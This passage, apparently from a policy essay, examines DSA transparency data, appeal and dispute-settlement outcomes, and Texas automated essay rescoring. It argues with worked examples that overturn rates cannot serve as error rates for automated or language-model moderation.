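Larger studies also find little detail. *Automated Transparency* (2024), cited in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026), estimates that more than 99.8 percent of statements cite the platform's own terms rather than a law. Such statements need not be vague, since a platform's terms can be very precise, but the database's form also lets platforms choose the category "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which covers anything that breaks the terms. Ranucci and colleagues argue that the form is partly to blame for vague statements. *When Transparency Falls Short*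 (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from 2024 and found that the problems researchers had noticed in the database's first months persisted a year after its launch.

On the form, platforms state whether software found the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated, but the form doesn't distinguish a language model from a keyword filter. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated. X marked almost none as automated, even though it often acted almost instantly.

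Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, yet their own transparency reports described extensive automated moderation. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already pointed out this mismatch. Meta may define automation differently in the two places, but outsiders still couldn't tell how many of its decisions a person had made.

Platforms' own counts of decisions can also differ from the database's. YouTube reported about 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms, excluding adverts, but the database contained only about 170,000. Statements can also arrive late, and X's median delay was 31 days. The database is therefore weak evidence of how much platforms rely on software, and it can't show how much they rely on language models.

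### An explanation that others can check

A record can be false however many fields it has. Brandes wrote a false record of a decision, changing a dissenting vote to agreement, and it passed every automatic check. Nothing in a record can prove that the record is true, so an explanation is most useful when it includes details that someone else can check against the post, the policy or the platform's logs.

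| Part of the explanation | In Mara's case | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The passage | "I'll burn you out" | Read the post |
| The rule | The ban on threats and its exception, as worded that day | Read the policy |
| The versions | The model, prompt and threshold in use | Inspect the platform's logs |
| The rerun | Verdicts on edited copies of the post | Repeat the runs |

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that suit the rerun. A factor is necessary if changing it changes the output. It is sufficient if the output stays the same when the tester keeps the factor and removes the other changeable information. The researchers applied the tests to invented cases, some of which involved judging whether prompts were harmful.

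Suppose the platform runs three versions of Mara's original post 20 times each, since a single verdict may be unstable:

| Version | Times removed |
|---|---|
| As written | 19 of 20 |
| Without "I'll burn you out" | 0 of 20 |
| "I left my neighbour a voicemail" instead of "My landlord left my neighbour a voicemail" | 19 of 20 |

The model leaves the post up when the quotation is deleted, so the explanation was right about which words mattered. But the model removes the post just as often when Mara reports the threat as when she makes it, which strongly suggests that it isn't applying the exception. Mara can show this to a reviewer even though nobody knows what happens inside the model.

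A test that deletes one passage at a time can miss a cause. In Mara's post with the address and the phone number, deleting either one alone would not change the outcome, so neither would seem to matter. The platform also has to test deleting both together. Testing every combination of *k* passages takes 2ᵏ − 1 tests, which is 7 for three passages but 1,023 for ten, so it makes sense to test only the passages named in the explanation.

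Each edit should change only what it is meant to change. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) raises this problem for edited images. Its system logs the prompts, random seeds and edits so auditors can trace what happened. A platform could give the author the passage and the rule, but keep the versions and reruns for reviewers and dispute settlement bodies, so spammers learn less.

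The rerun also needs the model that judged the post, which the platform may have replaced by the time the author appeals. The platform can keep the old model available until the appeal deadline, or run the edited copies on the day of the decision and save the results.

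## What the records of appeals show

Users in the EU have made about 165 million appeals to platforms since the DSA took effect. Platforms reversed 30 percent of the contested decisions, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The appeals concerned suspended accounts and demotions as well as removals.

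An overturn rate is the share of *reviewed* decisions that a reviewer reverses, and it depends heavily on who asks for a review. A 30 percent overturn rate therefore does not show that platforms get 30 percent of all their decisions wrong. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* comes close to that reading when it calls the reversal rate the nearest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate for platforms.

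### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform makes a million decisions against authors, and 5 percent are wrong. Authors appeal 10 percent of the wrong decisions and 2 percent of the right ones. Of the appealed decisions, reviewers reverse 90 percent of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5 percent of the right ones.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
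| Decisions | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appeals | 5,000 | 19,000 | 24,000 |
| Reversals | 4,500 | 950 | 5,450 |

Although only 5 percent of the decisions were wrong, 23 percent of appeals succeed (5,450 of 24,000). About one in six of these reversals is itself a mistake. The platform corrects only 4,500 of its 50,000 errors, or 9 percent, because most of the authors it wronged never appeal.

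The overturn rate can also change while the number of errors stays the same. If better notices led authors to contest only 0.5 percent of the right decisions, the rate would rise to 49 percent. If reviewers became stubborn and reversed only half of the wrong decisions they reviewed, it would fall to 14 percent. Judged by this rate, the platform would seem worse after improving its notices and better after its reviewers became stubborn.

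In general, let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong. Authors appeal a share *a*₁ of the wrong decisions and *a*₂ of the right ones, and reviewers reverse shares *r*₁ and *r*₂ of those appeals. Then

overturn rate = [*e* × *a*₁ × *r*₁ + (1 − *e*) × *a*₂ × *r*₂] / [*e* × *a*₁ + (1 − *e*) × *a*₂]

share of errors corrected = *a*₁ × *r*₁

If a platform publishes only its overturn rate, outsiders can't work out five unknowns from that one number. Somebody has to audit a random sample to learn *e*.

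### What platforms report about their own appeals

Maynard added up the figures that the largest platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The platforms disclosed outcomes for 45.3 million internal appeals and fully or partly reversed the original decision in 39.1 percent of them. Google Search logged another 17.8 million complaints without disclosing how many succeeded.

Reversal rates on appeal vary far too much between platforms to measure accuracy. YouTube reversed 9.6 percent of the decisions that users contested, TikTok 46.2 percent and the shopping site SHEIN 93.5 percent. SHEIN probably didn't get nine in ten of those decisions wrong, since some sellers may have won by supplying a missing document. Powell similarly noted that disability claimants could win with new evidence.

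YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes few mistakes, that its reviewers rarely admit them or that it gets many hopeless appeals. The DSA lets platforms temporarily stop processing complaints from people who keep filing manifestly unfounded ones. YouTube accounted for about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million such suspensions in that half-year. Either it attracts more unfounded appeals than other platforms, or it is much quicker to classify appeals as unfounded.

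TikTok's figures show how a high overturn rate can go with a low error rate. Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, reports that TikTok acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without human review in the same period, and that later checks confirmed 97.6 percent of its automated decisions. An error rate of 2.4 percent would mean 24,000 errors in a million decisions. If half of the people affected by those errors appealed, along with 14,000 people whose posts did break the rules, perfect reviewers would reverse 12,000 of 26,000 decisions, or 46 percent.

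That reconciliation works only if TikTok checked a random sample and didn't derive its figure from successful appeals.

### Removals and demotions on Facebook

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) is unusually helpful because it separates removals from demotions and shows how many of these decisions software made. The table covers ordinary, unpaid posts in the EU from January to June 2025. The percentages are calculated from Meta's totals and are approximate because some appeals concern decisions made before January.

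| Meta's action | Number | Made by software | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All removals | 23.8 million | 81% | 9% | 35% |
| Removals for violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% | 18% | 16% |
| Demotions after a fact-check | 9.0 million | 78% | 2% | 4% |
| All other demotions | 1.2 million | almost 100% | 18% | 56% |
| Demotions for violence and incitement | 5,600 | 100% | 25% | 60% |

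Authors appealed the demotions in the fourth row about twice as often as removals. Evidently many of them learned that Facebook had demoted their posts and cared enough to object. This is good evidence that notice of a demotion would not be too technical or trivial for ordinary users.

Meta lifted about 123,000 of these 1.2 million demotions after an appeal, or one in ten. Unlike the 56 percent, that share helps estimate the error rate. If most of the reversals were right, close to a tenth of the demotions were mistakes, and any mistaken demotions that weren't appealed would add to that.

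The rows on violence are the most relevant to Mara. People appear to have made most of the removals, and authors won 16 percent of their appeals. Software made all the demotions, and authors won 60 percent. Meta demotes posts that "may be problematic", so it acts on weaker evidence than when it removes them and should expect more mistakes. The difference therefore doesn't prove that software judges threats worse than people do.

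Other categories don't follow the pattern either. Software made over 99 percent of spam removals, and 27 percent of appeals in that category succeeded. It made 94 percent of nudity removals, and 55 percent of appeals there succeeded. The type of content seems to matter at least as much as whether a person or software judged it. Meta also doesn't split the appeals in each category by who made the original decision.

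Meta does publish an "automation overturn rate", the share of all automated actions that it later reversed. For Facebook and Instagram together, this was 4.1 percent. Meta calls the rate only a rough indicator, since some reversals don't correct errors and some errors never lead to a reversal. In the invented example above, the same calculation gives about 0.5 percent (5,450 / 1,000,000), a tenth of the true error rate.

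The rates for individual languages are even harder to interpret. For ordinary posts on Facebook, they range from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 23.1 percent in Italian and 24.7 percent in Maltese. The software may be worse at Italian, or Italian speakers may appeal more. Suppose the software removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, 200 of them wrongly, and reviewers correct every error that is appealed. If speakers of one language appeal half the errors and speakers of the other appeal a tenth, the rates are 10 percent and 2 percent. A regulator who relied on these rates would start with the language at 10 percent, although more wrongful removals remain uncorrected in the other.

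Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) uses another denominator, everything that people produced on Facebook and Instagram. It reports that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of this content in one quarter of 2025. Most posts break no rule and nobody considers removing them, so this figure would be small even if a large share of removals were wrong. People produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so 0.1 percent would be hundreds of millions of items.

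Meta's median time to decide an appeal on Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours, which would be fast enough to get Mara's warning back while tenants were still looking. But the median doesn't measure how long a person spends on each case.

These Facebook figures all predate the advanced AI systems that Meta announced in March 2026, and none reports on language models separately. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that platforms have had to use a common reporting format since July 2025. That will make comparisons easier, but readers still won't be able to infer an error rate from an overturn rate.

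### Disputes that leave the platform

Very few people go further than an internal appeal. Maynard counted 14,989 cases that users took to dispute settlement bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal appeals. The platforms lost 85.5 percent of the 7,770 that reached a decision. Maynard suggests this may be because only the stronger cases get this far, or because platforms favor themselves in internal reviews.

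A third explanation, which may account for much of the figure, is *default decisions*. A dispute settlement body usually needs the platform to send it the disputed content. If the platform doesn't, the body may make a default decision, which means it rules for the user without judging the content.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) shows how common this is. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in those twelve months, of which about 12,400 fell within its remit and contained enough information. By the end of March it had made 10,285 decisions:

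- It reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases (17 percent).
- It reviewed the content and agreed with the platform in 1,193 (12 percent).
- It ruled for the user by default in 7,378 (72 percent).

The Centre overturned 59 percent of decisions where it reviewed the content. The figure rises to 88 percent if default decisions count as losses for the platform. If the Centre had been able to review everything, the rate could have been anywhere from 17 percent, if the platforms were right in every default case, to 88 percent, if they were always wrong. The true figure would depend on why the content was missing. For example, if a platform sent content only when it was confident in its decision, its reviewed decisions would look better than the rest.

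The platforms have given several reasons for not sending content. Some told the Centre they couldn't find it, although the user had supplied the details the platforms had agreed would be enough. YouTube said in 2025 that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to the news report *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since made a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content.

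Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. Facebook and Instagram users brought more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. Across all platforms, the Centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions and overturned 35 percent of them. So a business owner like Camille Hanson would probably have won by default, without anyone outside Meta examining what she had posted.

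When a platform removes a single post, the person who posted it has a better chance of a real review, but still only about one in three. The Centre overturned 52 percent of the nearly 600 removals it reviewed. For removals under rules on violence and crime, it overturned 12 of 20. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 78 percent, so Mara can't conclude much from that result.

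The Centre overturned 63 percent of the decisions to leave reported content up, a higher rate than for removals. In Facebook's internal appeals, by contrast, people won more often when they wanted their own post restored (35 percent) than when they wanted someone else's removed (about 10 percent).

Selection could explain much of the difference, because an expert who picks out clear violations will win more often than a user who reports whatever seems offensive. Many of the Centre's disputes about content that stayed up came from organisations that study hate speech and know the platforms' rules. The Slovak group digiQ won 84 percent of its reviewed disputes.

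The Centre took 65 days on average to decide a case. It began to accept disputes about demotion only in March 2026, the last month its report covers, so there is no overturn rate for them yet. If Mara's dispute took the average time, the flat would almost certainly have a new tenant by the time the Centre decided it.

### What happens after the user wins

User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. In cases where it carried out a substantive legal review, the figure was 72.1 percent. In cases where it expected the platform to supply the restricted content, it decided 66 percent on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the user's favor.

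Eder and Russo work for User Rights, a dispute settlement body that needs people to believe disputes are worth bringing. But they also report the least flattering part of the record, which is what platforms do with the decisions. The decisions aren't binding, so a user who wins may get nothing.

User Rights measures the results of appeals in two ways. The first is how often the platform ends up treating the content as User Rights thinks it should, including cases where User Rights agreed with the platform's original decision. This happened in 64.9 percent of cases overall, but in close to 90 percent at TikTok and about 13 percent at Meta. The second is how often the person who complained gets what they asked for, which happened in 69 percent of cases at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and less than 7 percent at Meta's platforms.

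Mara's chances therefore depend more on which company runs her local group than on whether she is right. Of 100 people like her who brought disputes against Meta, fewer than seven could expect to get what they wanted.

Some platforms correct the decision as soon as they hear about the dispute. User Rights starts by sending the platform the user's explanation and inviting it to reconsider, and 35.8 percent of its completed cases ended with a correction at this stage. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 percent at another. This is the best outcome for an author, since she doesn't have to wait for a ruling and then hope that the platform accepts it.

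The Appeals Centre doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms carry out its decisions. In one case it describes, a Czech photographer complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude that complied with Meta's rules, and Meta restored the picture in March. But three campaign groups, including digiQ, received more than 1,000 decisions on content that platforms had left up, and the Centre knows of only a handful that the platforms implemented.

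### Whether an appeal makes a decision feel fairer

One argument for appeals is that Mara deserves a hearing even if she loses. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested something close to this in a large online experiment, described in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020). They compared several forms of appeal against automated moderation with having no appeal, and measured whether people found the decision fair, accountable and trustworthy, and how much control they felt they had.

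None of the appeal designs did better than having no appeal. Besides disputing the decision itself, many people used the appeal to object to automation, inconsistent enforcement or the aims of moderation, complaints that a reviewer of a single post cannot settle.

The experiment is six years old and predates both the DSA and language models that can respond to an author's particular arguments, so a modern appeal might do better. It also measured how people felt, not how many errors an appeal corrects. Still, it is evidence against assuming that people will feel better treated just because a platform adds an appeal form.

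The Appeals Centre's experience with default decisions supports the same conclusion. Every week it hears from frustrated users, including some who formally won. They wanted someone to look at their case and restore their account, but winning by default often achieved neither.

### Machine-scored essays in Texas

Texas's standardised tests, known as STAAR, offer a useful comparison because an automated engine scores students' written answers and humans hear the appeals. The engine scores the answers first, and at least 25 percent then go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency.

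The engine probably isn't a language model judge. The Verge Today's *Texas staar exam graders ai automated scoring engine* reports that its developers trained it on about 3,000 human-scored answers and that the agency called it a closed system that differs from AI. The San Antonio Report carried a statement that the engine can't generalise to other prompts, which also suggests an older kind of trained scorer.

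Families and schools can ask for a human to rescore a test. This costs $50, and agency officials said the fee was in place before automated scoring began. According to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, there is no charge if the score goes up.

In one school year, students took more than 3 million reading tests. By the time *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Longview News-Journal) reported the results, schools and families had requested rescoring for about 21,600 of them, and nearly 6,200 scores had changed. Those changes amount to 28 percent of the requests but only 0.2 percent of the tests. Neither figure is the scoring engine's error rate, although critics of the engine can cite the first and the agency prefers the second.

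The fee affects who asks. If a higher score is worth *V* dollars to a family and the chance of getting one is *q*, a request pays off when

*q* × *V* > (1 − *q*) × 50

A family that values a higher score at $100 should appeal only if it thinks its chance of success is above one in three. The fee therefore discourages weak appeals, which raises the overturn rate without making the engine less accurate. It also discourages families who can't risk $50, even if their case is strong.

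School districts can afford to appeal on a larger scale. Dallas submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring and 35 percent of the scores rose, according to the radio station 96.9 KISS FM. If the district paid the fee for every unchanged score, the appeals cost about $176,000. All In Learning sells software, *STAAR Writing Rescore Advisor AI*, that picks out the essays most likely to gain from a rescore, and advertises 2,000 successful rescores for a single district. Better selection would also raise the overturn rate.

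Rescoring can't lower a score, so it can make the engine look less accurate than it is. If the engine scored 100 essays correctly, and human scorers then gave 20 of them a point too many and another 20 a point too few, the rule would ignore the lower scores. Twenty students would gain a point, and the engine would appear to have been wrong 20 percent of the time. According to the Longview News-Journal, a judge said that a changed score shows that two scorers disagreed, but not which of them was right.

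This rule is still fair to students, who would be afraid to appeal if they could lose points. Platforms could likewise assure authors that an appeal won't lead to a harsher penalty, but they would then have to allow for the bias when they used the results of appeals to measure accuracy.

Texas has also begun to review some essays that nobody has appealed. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has automatically had people rescore longer answers when a student is one point from the next performance level. The agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that a state law, House Bill 8, requires this from the 2027–28 school year and that the agency started early. These students now get a second look even if their parents have never heard of rescoring.

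A separate review in 2026 suggests that a system can miss many scoring errors when it waits for requests. The agency checked more than 1.6 million exams and raised about 1.7 percent of the scores, according to The Texas Tribune. That is about 27,000 students, more than four times as many as gained from requests, even though 28 percent of requests succeeded. The review covered brief typed answers that the automated engine hadn't scored, so it provides no evidence about the engine.
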